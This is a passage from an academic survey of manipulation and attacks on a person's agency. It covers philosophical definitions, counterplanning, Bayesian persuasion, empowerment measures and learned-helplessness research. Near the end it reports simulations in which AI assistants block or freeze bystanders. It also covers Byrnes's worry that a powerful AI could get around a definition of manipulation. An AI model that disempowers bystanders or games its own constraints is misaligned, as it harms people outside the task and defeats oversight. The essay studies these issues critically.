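One popular view is that manipulators bypass reason. The clearest examples are mostly imaginary. If a message too brief to notice could make people drink Coke, it would change what they did without any input from their judgment, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real subliminal advertising is almost certainly far weaker than people imagine. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) retells a story in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. If all manipulation worked like this, Swarup's assumption would hold, since Skinner never decided to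 move.

But people usually manipulate each other by flattering, sulking and nagging, and the target thinks about it and then makes a choice. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a looser definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die, and the patient probably won't notice that the wording made a difference.

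Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this definition. A teenager who wants a new phone nags openly, and most people know when a relative is trying to make them feel guilty. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

The loosest version counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, objects that this includes far too much, such as dressing smartly for a job interview or patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. It would also include nearly all speech, because tone of voice influences listeners without being an argument. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt depending on the speaker's tone.

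A manipulator can also use good reasoning. Cohen discusses a case by the philosopher Moti Gorin in which Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks up the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James relies on Jacques to follow the arguments to the end, and doesn't bypass or distort his reasoning.

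### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

On a second view, manipulation is trickery. Noggle wrote in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Othello reasons and decides throughout, but he acts on a false belief and unjustified jealousy.

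Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, doubts that manipulation has to produce a faulty result. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a careless designer might count as manipulative on similar grounds if their software tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones change users' behaviour, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

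Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out cases of pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it because she is intimidated. The doctor hasn't tricked her. He hasn't coerced her either, because refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation.

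In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that manipulation by trickery and manipulation by pressure, and so Iago and the doctor, have something in common: both get the target to make a mistake. He calls this the Mistake Account. A trick leads the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. Pressure leads the target to make a weak-willed choice, one that goes against her own judgment of what is best. Suppose Mara's manager asks her every hour to work on Saturday. She thinks a day's revision is worth more to her than being left in peace, but by Friday she is worn down and says yes.

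Pressure doesn't always seem to work this way. Suppose Mara doesn't much care which film she sees with a friend, and knows he will sulk all evening unless she lets him choose. Giving in is sensible, so she makes no mistake, but most people would still call the sulking manipulative. Noggle could answer that she has simply made a trade. He grants in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on manipulation that it remains to be seen whether people will accept his claim about weakness of will.

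Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a definition has failed. In *Manipulation* (2025), he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with several criteria, none of them necessary. The criteria are united by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine, or "mechanification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make the metaphor fit, including getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of openness, effects the target doesn't want, and behaviour that people wouldn't expect in the situation. The more of these features an influence has, the more clearly it is manipulation, but there is no sharp boundary.

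In one of Cohen's examples, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel, which he is about to follow himself. He knows that she has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives the advice in a flat, bored voice to keep her from guessing his plans. Cohen considers this manipulative, though Michael's reasons are good and he wants what is best for her. Cohen uses the case against Gorin's definition, but it is at least as much of a problem for Noggle's, since Michael is trying to prevent a mistake. Noggle would probably have to say that Michael is just being tactful.

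*Manipulation* (De Marco and Davies, 2026) introduces an exchange in the Journal of Practical Ethics in which Noggle and Cohen each set out their view and respond to the other's. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in a way that can explain why manipulation is. People often feel violated when they find out that someone has manipulated them, but not when they find out that they have added up a bill wrongly.

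Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is inherently wrong or even inherently bad. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also describes manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when arguing would achieve nothing or make things worse.

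If Cohen is right, the fact that somebody manipulated Mara doesn't show that she lost any agency. Noggle's account implies that something went wrong in her thinking or self-control, but people with a great deal of agency make mistakes every day, so one mistake isn't evidence that she has become less able to choose goals and carry out plans.

### Taking over someone's agency

Raz's claim that manipulation perverts how people decide without changing their options is true of Iago, but not of every case. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone in these circumstances if an officer requests it. She has no false beliefs and reasons well. The man gets his way by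 changing her options. Noggle prefers not to call this manipulation, and compares the difference between this and manipulation to the difference between herding cattle and riding a horse.

Emotional blackmail is harder to classify. If a friend threatens to end their friendship unless Tonya does as he asks, she can no longer refuse and keep the friendship. Refusing looks like one of Pettit's penalised options, but the threat also works on her feelings as directly as a lie could.

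Philosophers also disagree about whether the target of manipulation loses agency. Sunstein writes in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong on Kantian grounds because they deprive people of agency. Massimo Renzo (2025) also starts from Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but he argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons by exploiting the very capacity people use to respond to them. On Renzo's view, Othello keeps his agency and Iago uses it, since Iago's plan depends on Othello being able to draw conclusions from a handkerchief and act on them.

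Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the wrongness of manipulation has little to do with autonomy. Her first reason is that manipulators normally leave the choice to their targets and count on them to make it. Her second is that an autonomous person would not rationally object to all manipulation. People who are courting often manage what the other person sees and feels, and Buss thinks romantic love may require this.

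Defenders of autonomy can accept what she says about courtship and conclude that this kind of manipulation isn't wrong. Her first argument is harder to answer, but it shows only that the target still chooses. If agency includes making plans that work, a person with false beliefs about how to reach their goals has less of it, at least in pursuing those goals.

At the other extreme, Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that in some cases the target doesn't act intentionally at all. On the standard theory, an action is intentional only if the right mental state causes it in the right way. Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused him to let go, but only by unnerving him, so he didn't let go intentionally.

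In a case by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist works out what someone intends to do and then decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed for it. The person's body moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides how it moves, so many philosophers deny that the person has acted.

Buckareff applies this to a thought experiment by Derk Pereboom. Just before Professor Plum starts deliberating, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he will decide to murder Ms White. Pereboom assumes that Plum acts intentionally but isn't responsible. Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't even act intentionally, because other people have intervened in his decision-making and fixed its outcome. A device that intervened on their behalf would have the same effect.

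The comparison is questionable because Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces the movement himself, while Plum still weighs reasons, however selfishly. Even if Buckareff is right, his argument covers only manipulators who can alter a brain directly and guarantee the result. Mara's manager can influence her only through what she sees and hears, and she may ignore him.

Her manager depends on her agency more in some attacks than in others. When he keeps changing her roster, he only wants her planning to fail. When he shapes her desires, he needs her to plan well, because he wants a capable team leader, but she loses some say over what she plans for. When he discourages her, he exploits her good sense about what is worth attempting. A gaslighter relies at first on the victim's trust and reasoning, and may eventually damage both.

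Swarup's assumption therefore holds almost by definition for planning disruption, but whether it holds for the other three attacks depends on how much the adversary does and how long the effects last. A single lie that Mara soon corrects leaves her as capable as before. But if she spends three years working towards goals that her manager chose, her competence in pursuing them does little to offset the loss of agency.

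### Manipulating someone into keeping her resolution

A manipulator may also help a person carry out her own plan. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her so that she stays away.

Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could say that Irving does nothing wrong. Yet it would surely have been better if he had found an honest way to help Tonya. Another answer is that he reduces her autonomy briefly but increases it overall. Renzo objects to this kind of help because the manipulator still imposes an end of his own. Irving's end happens to be that Tonya achieves hers, but he hasn't left her free to decide whether to pursue her end.

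The encyclopedia doesn't specify Irving's tactics, and the effect on Tonya's agency depends heavily on which he uses. He might remind her of the night her partner locked her out in the snow. That is true and relevant, so by Noggle's standard it isn't manipulation even if Irving says it to frighten her. He might claim, falsely, that her sister will never speak to her again if she goes back. That false belief may spoil a few conversations with her sister, but Tonya keeps control of her money, her time and whom she sees. Or he might convince her that she can't trust her own judgment and should ask him before deciding anything. All three tactics could keep her away from her partner, but the last would leave her depending on Irving much as she used to depend on the man she left.

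The case for helping her this way also assumes that going back would be weakness of will. If so, then on the Mistake Account Irving causes a small mistake to prevent a much worse one. But Tonya may have reconsidered for a reason, such as having run out of money and having nowhere to sleep after Friday. On Bratman's theory, a sensible planner reopens a plan when circumstances change like this, and Irving would be stopping her from doing so. He could still be right that going back is too dangerous, but then finding her somewhere to stay would help her more than lying about her sister.

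Irving may find it hard to tell weakness from a change of mind, particularly if he is sure he knows best. Sarah Skwire made a related criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who wrote a book about manipulative marketing. She thought they were too quick to suspect manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the economists considered irrational.

### Emotions and attention

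Swarup's six attacks target actions, plans, desires, beliefs and options. Manipulators also work on emotions and attention. Neither is on his list, perhaps because the BDI model has no separate place for them. Noggle counts emotion as a third "lever" beside belief and desire.

In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic she planned with Peter and Paul. It would be appropriate for Peter to feel a little sad. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her instead. In another, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may soon lay people off, and Jack brings this up to make her too anxious to stand up to him.

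The first case is arguably an attack on belief. If Peter is angry with Mary, he presumably thinks she has let him down, and Paul must have given him that idea. Many emotions depend on beliefs and desires. Fear, for example, involves wanting something and thinking it unlikely or under threat. On this view, attacking an emotion means attacking the belief it depends on.

Jill's case doesn't reduce so easily. She already knew about the possible layoffs, she was right to worry about them, and she wanted to keep her job as much before the conversation as after it. Jack has changed only what is on her mind while she decides about the holidays. Noggle explains this with the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions determine which facts people notice, which questions they ask and which options they consider. Fear normally helps by directing attention to a relevant danger, such as an approaching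 tornado. Jack uses it to direct Jill's attention to the layoffs, which have no bearing on the holidays.

An adversary can also attack a person's attention without provoking strong emotion. Noggle counts flooding someone with irrelevant facts as manipulation, and Mara's forty loan offers would have a similar effect.

Both kinds of case fit under planning disruption if that covers everything that impairs the process of working out what to do. The planning theory supports this broad reading, since Bratman thinks people need plans because they can't attend to everything. Jill's case could also go under desire shaping, because Swarup's definition includes influencing which goals a person selects. So the six attacks can probably include attention, though neither heading suggests it.

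Lasting emotions are harder to classify. Suppose Tonya's partner has frightened her for years. She knows there is a women's refuge in town, believes it would take her in, and wants to be safe. But when she is afraid, she thinks only about how to get through the evening without an argument, and the refuge doesn't cross her mind. She doesn't think leaving is impossible, so her partner hasn't discouraged her in Swarup's sense, and the refuge is still open to her. He has arguably disrupted her planning, although she still plans her evenings very well. Tonya is a little like Raz's woman on the island with the fierce animal, except that the animal left that woman with no other options.

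An adversary might also want to change a person's emotions without targeting any particular belief or plan. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes how Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw for a week in 2012. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words, and the company's researchers then looked at the emotions that the users displayed online. The researchers didn't have to convince anyone of anything in particular. A person's mood can affect all sorts of decisions, so it is hard to predict which of her beliefs or plans such an influence would affect.

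The best reason to treat emotions and attention as separate targets is practical. An investigator who asked Jill about her beliefs, desires and plans before and after the conversation might find that only her holiday plan had changed, and conclude that Jack had persuaded her. The remedies also differ. Someone who has been told a lie needs the truth, but Jill already has all the facts. It might be enough for her to say that she will decide about the holidays tomorrow.

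## Formal models of attacks on agency

It is hard to tell whether Jack attacked Jill's planning or her desires, partly because nobody can observe either directly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data, so a programmer can see which of them an adversary has changed. Formal models also produce the kind of numbers that Swarup wants from a theory of agency.

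### Where each attack enters the loop

Rao and Georgeff's agents run in a loop. Textbooks usually divide it into seven steps, shown here with Mara in place of the program.

1. Observe. Mara reads the roster and her e-mails. Her manager can corrupt her belief formation (A5) at this point by forging the college's letters or flooding her inbox.
2. Revise beliefs. She updates what she takes to be true. If he has taught her to distrust the college, she draws the wrong conclusion even from a genuine letter (A5 again). If he has merely told her that she can't pass, she adds one false belief (A4).
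3. Generate options. She lists the goals she could pursue, given her beliefs, desires and existing commitments. Discouragement takes effect here, because nursing drops off the list.
4. Deliberate. She commits herself to one or more of these goals. Desire shaping (A3) puts the supervisor's badge on the list or makes it look more attractive than the rest.
5. Plan. She works out how to reach the goal, unless planning disruption (A2) prevents it.
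6. Execute. She takes the next action in the plan, and plan blocking (A1) makes it fail.
7. Reconsider. She decides whether to carry on, make a new plan or give up the goal, and then starts again. Planning disruption can enter here too, if her manager keeps getting her to reopen a settled plan.

Option restriction (A6) has no step of its own, because it changes the world that Mara observes and acts in.

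An attack at one step often becomes visible only at a later one. A forged exam date enters at the first step and spoils Mara's plan at the fifth, but nobody notices until the sixth, when she arrives a day late. Someone who saw only her arrival would probably think she had been careless.

In Rao and Georgeff's version of the loop, the program drops any intention it believes to be unachievable, so one false belief is enough to make it drop an intention.

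The loop doesn't record how often plans fail. A simple form of the self-monitoring Swarup recommends would compare the number of failures with the number the agent normally expects. If plans like Mara's usually work four times in five, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so she has good reason to look for a common cause (though it may be a fault in the rostering app and not her manager). If such plans usually work only one time in five, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 1 in 3, and five failures are almost no evidence of a common cause. People whose plans often fail anyway are therefore the least able to detect an attack this way.

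### Blocking a goal and not just a plan

The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell called planning against an opponent "counterplanning". *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) describes POLITICS, a program that interpreted short accounts of international conflicts. The program worked out how each side might obstruct the other, using general rules that Carbonell thought would apply to most human conflicts. About forty rules were enough for most situations.

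Carbonell illustrates the method with a guard who wants to stop a prisoner from escaping. The guard first tries to find out the prisoner's plan. If he can't, he asks himself what he would do in the prisoner's place and blocks that plan, for instance by keeping the keys out of reach. If he can't think of an escape plan, he takes a general precaution, such as pointing a gun at the prisoner and threatening to shoot. In Swarup's terms, this last step is option restriction. The guard gives up if stopping the prisoner would be worse for him than the escape.

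Some of the rules involve deceit. In one of Carbonell's stories, John and Bill are both courting Mary at a party, and Bill is doing better. John telephones the host to say that Bill's house is on fire, and Bill rushes home. John has blocked Bill's plan by giving him a false belief, so the call could count as A1 or A5, depending on whether we classify it by purpose or method.

Carbonell's rules also cover the victim, who should respond to a blocked plan by looking for another way to the same goal, unless overcoming the obstruction would be easier. An adversary who wants to be sure of winning therefore has to block something that every way to the goal requires. Researchers in automated planning call this a landmark, a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves the goal.

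Suppose Mara can get into nursing school in two ways:

- Exam route: book the exam, pass it, get a signed employment record, enrol.
- Course route: complete an evening course, get a signed employment record, enrol.

If her manager puts her on shift on the day of the exam, she takes the evening course instead. The exam is not a landmark, so blocking it delays her but doesn't stop her from reaching the goal. The employment record is a landmark because both routes need it. If only the manager can sign it, he can stop her by refusing, without knowing which route she has chosen. But if the college also accepts payslips, the record is no longer a landmark and his refusal has little effect. A college can protect applicants from hostile employers by accepting more than one kind of proof.

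Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2018) automated this kind of attack in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*. Their program uses an opponent's first few actions to infer the most likely goal, then lists the landmarks the opponent must pass to reach it. It blocks the first one it can reach in time. In their example, police cameras record a fugitive passing a point on the road to the airport. He must pass two more junctions, and the police can set up only one roadblock, so they put it at the nearer one.

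An adversary who waits to learn a person's goal may run out of time to block it. In *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022), the same team had the program start moving immediately towards a position close, on average, to the landmarks of all the opponent's possible goals. They compared the two methods on 100 random problems in each of four settings. In a police chase, moving early raised the share of opponents stopped from 30% to 50%. In a setting closer to Mara's, where one company tried to hire graduates and a rival booked interviews with them for the same times, it raised the share from 70% to 90%. A manager who takes charge of Mara's documents, hours and transport before he knows what she wants would gain a similar advantage.

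These opponents were easy targets, however, because the program knew what they could do, saw everything they did and had a list of goals that always included the right one. They also never changed their plans, whereas a person who realised what was happening could hide her goal by starting with a misleading step, or get the record signed before she told anyone about nursing. The percentages measure how often an opponent missed one goal, which is weak evidence of lost agency. Losing a landmark that many goals share, such as a passport or a bank account, is much more serious than missing one goal.

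### An adviser she understands perfectly

Discouraging someone may not require lies or bad reasoning. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how far one person can steer another without either. They called this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule.

Suppose Mara thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a nursing course is good, and will enrol only if the probability is above 0.5. (This suits someone who thinks that joining a bad course is exactly as unfortunate as missing a good one.) An adviser can find out whether the course is good, but he wants her to stay away. He commits himself to a rule, and she knows what it is. If the course is bad, he always warns her off. If it is good, he warns her off in 3 cases out of 7. The results for 100 such courses would be:

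| | He warns her off | He doesn't warn her |
|---|---|---|
| Good course | 30 | 40 |
| Bad course | 30 | 0 |

When he warns her, the probability that the course is good is 30/60, or 0.5. That isn't above her threshold, so she stays away. When he doesn't warn her, she knows the course is good and enrols. He keeps her away 60% of the time, although only 30% of the courses are bad.

He can't do better than this. If he warned her off 35 of the good courses, 35 of his 65 warnings would be about good ones. A course he warned her about would then have a 0.54 probability of being good, and she would enrol anyway.

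Without the adviser, Mara would enrol every time and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With him, she is right to enrol in 40 cases and right to stay away in 30, which also makes 70. He has only changed her mistakes from joining 30 bad courses to missing 30 good ones.

One could argue that she has lost no agency. She has no false beliefs about the adviser, she reasons correctly, and her decisions are as good by her own standard as they were before. A person who fully understands her source of information can't do worse on average by taking the information into account, because she can always ignore it.

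On the other hand, she now gets into a good course in 40 cases instead of 70, and the adviser decides which good ones she misses. An honest adviser would have warned her only about the bad courses, and she would have been right every time. If this adviser replaced an honest one, she makes 30 fewer correct decisions in 100. If she would otherwise have had no advice, he has steered her without making her decisions any worse, which seems to be influence without a loss of agency, at least as long as she remains free to look for a better adviser.

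His influence also depends on how much she wants to be a nurse. If missing a good course would be much worse for her than joining a bad one, she might enrol whenever the probability that the course was good was above 0.2. The adviser could then keep her away at most 37.5% of the time.

Mara's manager can do far more damage because she doesn't know his rule. Suppose she believes he warns her only about bad courses. He can then warn her about all 100, and she will avoid them all and be right only 30 times. The drop from 70 to 30 comes entirely from her false belief about how he gives advice. In this example, discouragement makes her decisions worse only if something also corrupts how she forms beliefs.

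### Counting what a person can bring about

To measure options, computer scientists often use empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the situations that result. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action:

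I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she will do.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations a person can reach. Suppose Mara can reach any of five situations: the warehouse, nursing school, a shop job, a job in another town, or a year looking after her mother. Her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If her manager closes off two of them, it falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If a lottery decides where she ends up, whatever she does, her empowerment is zero.

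The formula misses many losses of agency. If the manager makes all five situations miserable but leaves them distinct, Mara still has 2.32 bits, even though this is what Swarup means by option restriction. The formula may also miss planning disruption, because it assumes that she will find the best way to use her actions, however long that takes.

Desire shaping doesn't change the score because the formula doesn't include desires. This is sometimes an advantage. Berlin's prisoner can't raise his empowerment by learning to like his cell, which is the result Berlin wanted. But the score also doesn't measure whether Mara chose the badge for herself.

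False beliefs affect measured empowerment only if we calculate it from what the person believes. Kathy can stay in the unlocked shed or leave, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. She thinks she can only stay, so calculating from her beliefs gives zero. The second figure reflects her discouragement, but a similar calculation would overrate somebody who wrongly believed that a locked door was open. Researchers would need both figures, and finding out what Kathy believes is much harder than checking whether the door is locked.

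### Empowerment and goals

Researchers have recently tried to connect empowerment with what people want to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of capability. This measure is based on how likely the person would be to attain each goal on a list if she tried.

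The two can differ widely. Suppose an AI assistant can set up a person's surroundings in one of two ways, after which she has three turns to act. In the first setup, she has seven switches that do nothing she cares about. She can flip one or none on each turn, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second setup, she can reach any one of her four goals on any one of the three turns, or do nothing, so there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the setup with the useless switches.

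In another example, each of two buttons works as labeled 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the wiring. The person now never gets what she wants, but an observer can still learn 0.9 bits from the outcome about which goal she was pursuing. Her empowerment doesn't change either, because she could press the other button if she knew about the swap.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that if a person can reliably attain any one of several mutually exclusive goals, her empowerment must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. For four goals, the minimum is 2 bits. So if Mara's empowerment falls below 2 bits, she can't be sure of attaining whichever of four such goals she picks. Empowerment of 2 bits or more doesn't guarantee that she can.

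*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise objects that empowerment ignores goals, and adds that it ignores the limits of human reasoning. The paper proposes a measure based on a model of how people behave, which can include what they know about the AI and what they expect from others. This measure could detect discouragement and perhaps planning disruption. But it is only as accurate as its model of the person, and an adversary who keeps changing Mara's circumstances also makes her harder to model.

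In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a version of empowerment to measure lost agency in a simulation. On a small grid with walls and movable boxes, an AI assistant helped a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursued their own goals. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if they scored lower on this measure than with an assistant that acted at random.

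They tested 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each kind in two ways. Depending on the assistant and its training, the bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of layouts. Some assistants blocked the bystander's path or sat on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Both the highest and lowest figures came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns. The figure was 96% when these assistants tried to infer the user's goal and 27% when they maximised the user's empowerment instead. None of the assistants had any aim concerning the bystander, so the bystander lost empowerment without an adversary.

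In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost it and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. The bystanders in all these simulations never learned to avoid the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would have this effect.

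Yang and colleagues also calculated the mutual information from how the person actually behaves, rather than using its maximum possible value. Taken literally, this gives a score of zero to anyone who is certain to choose nursing, even if all five doors are open. The score would fall just as much if Mara made up her own mind as if her manager narrowed her interests.

### Whether any formula can capture manipulation

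The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that a better formula will solve these problems. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he looks for a "True Name" for manipulation, some researchers' term for a definition exact enough to build into a powerful AI without the AI finding a way around it. He guesses that manipulation has no such definition.

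Byrnes argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on treating a person's will as uncaused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. But everyone's desires have causes, and the better an AI could predict how people respond to what it tells them, the less use it would have for the idea of an uncaused will. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't.

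Byrnes then goes through several proposed definitions of manipulation. One compares what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This definition would count telling her a true and important fact as manipulation, since facts change what people want. Another depends on whether she is moving towards or away from what she would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes thinks this one is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

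A third proposal is for the AI to give people information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well but would make the AI a poor teacher. To explain something difficult, a teacher has to care whether the student understands it, and what people understand affects what they want.

One commenter on the essay argues that a natural definition probably exists. A general intelligence has to divide large problems into smaller ones. If the part working on one problem could take over the parts working on the others, the whole system would fail, so any successful intelligence must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other. The commenter admits that this argument doesn't supply the definition. Byrnes replies that human minds don't consist of such separate parts, and that people work on one piece of a plan at a time while keeping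 the rest in the back of their minds.

Byrnes's standard is also stricter than Swarup's purpose requires. A definition for a powerful AI to follow has to hold up when the AI looks for ways around it. But a researcher who wants to know whether Mara has lost options can learn something from a rough measure, as long as nobody is trying to game it. The fall from 2.32 to 1.58 bits is evidence that she has lost options, even though the measure leaves out her desires.

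But Mara's adviser illustrates Byrnes's difficulty. A second adviser might want to help her but be too cautious, and mistake 3 good courses in 7 for bad ones. He would give the same warnings as the first adviser, so every number in the table would stay the same, yet only the first is trying to keep her away from the courses. To tell them apart, Mara would have to show each adviser proof that a course is good and see who withdraws his warning.

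## Experiments on lost control, coercion and obstructive design

The opponents in the counterplanning simulations kept trying no matter how often the program blocked them, but people sometimes give up after repeated failures. If blocking someone's plans (A1) teaches them to stop trying, an adversary could discourage them (A4) without telling them anything. Experiments on dogs in the 1960s seemed to show this, but two of the psychologists who ran them have since reversed their explanation.

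### Learned helplessness

In 1967, Overmier and Seligman gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. When the dogs later received shocks they could escape, they failed to learn how. The pain alone might have caused this, so Seligman and Steven Maier ran an experiment with three groups of eight dogs to separate the effects of pain from those of lack of control. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes this experiment.

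- Dogs in the first group received shocks in a hammock and could end each one by pressing a panel with their noses.
- The second group received exactly the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing.
- The third group received no shocks.

A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups escaped readily, but six of the eight dogs in the second group never did. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the difference between them must have come from whether the dogs could stop the shocks.

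Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal has control over an outcome if some action makes the outcome more or less likely than it would be without that action:

p(outcome | action) ≠ p(outcome | no action)

If a shock stops 50% of the time when a dog presses the panel and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the dog has some control. If the shock is equally likely to stop whatever the dog does, the dog has no control, and its empowerment over the shock is zero bits. Maier and Seligman argued that the second group had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks and expected the same in the box.

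The dogs lost nothing by giving up in the hammock, where no effort would have helped, but giving up was a mistake in the box, where they could have escaped. Similarly, Mara loses little by not booking exams while her manager blocks every one. The worry is that she still won't book one after he has left.

The effect was neither universal nor lasting. Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, a third escaped normally afterwards. Overmier and Seligman found that the effect had disappeared after 48 hours. In rats, the effect also depended on how hard escape was. Rats that had received inescapable shocks did as well as others when one bar press ended the shock, but not when it took three.

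In experiments with people, psychologists used loud noises and puzzles instead of shocks. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) concluded that inescapable events and insoluble problems both lead people to expect that their efforts will make no difference. Maier and Seligman illustrate the effect with two students solving 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order. The first student sees the pattern after four. The second, who has just faced a series of insoluble problems, fails ten of the first eleven and seems to stop trying about a minute into each. He then solves six slowly, sees the pattern and solves the last three immediately. He recovers within the session, so the example is weak evidence that failure in one part of life makes people passive for months in another.

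### Why Maier and Seligman changed their minds

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They now think that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged suffering, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain the evidence in *From helplessness to controllability*. In rats, shocks activate brainstem cells that release serotonin, which increases fear and inhibits escape. If a rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells.

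Two experiments support this account. In the first, researchers silenced the prefrontal region in rats that could end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still turned the wheel as well as ever, but later behaved as if they had never had control. In the second, researchers activated the region in rats that had no control, and those rats later escaped well. The theory also explains why the effect of uncontrollable shocks is so brief, since the brainstem cells stay oversensitive for only a few days. The protection that comes from having had control lasts much longer, and rats that had controlled shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later.

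The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that the evidence for the new theory doesn't yet rule out the original explanation. Most of the work also used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but being able to stop the shocks didn't protect them. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in a similar way.

If the reversal is right, a run of blocked plans might make Mara passive even if she learned nothing from them. She could know the real pass rate, think her chances were reasonable, and still not apply. That would be closer to planning disruption than to discouragement, and a reassuring letter from the college wouldn't help. Succeeding at something else might help more, even at something as small as getting a shift changed. However, this extrapolates a long way from experiments that gave rats tail shocks.

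The reversal also leaves open the simpler possibility that people may stop trying because they infer from their failures that another attempt isn't worth the fee. Mara might stop for that reason regardless of what happens in her brainstem, and she could be right as long as her manager stays.

### Acting under orders

Experiments on coercion have mostly measured how it feels. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* defines the sense of agency as the feeling of being the author of one's own actions and their consequences. Asking people who have done harm under orders about this feeling is unreliable, because denying that they felt in control helps them avoid blame. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) therefore used an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards,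 they usually judge the interval to be shorter if they pressed deliberately than if somebody pushed their finger down.

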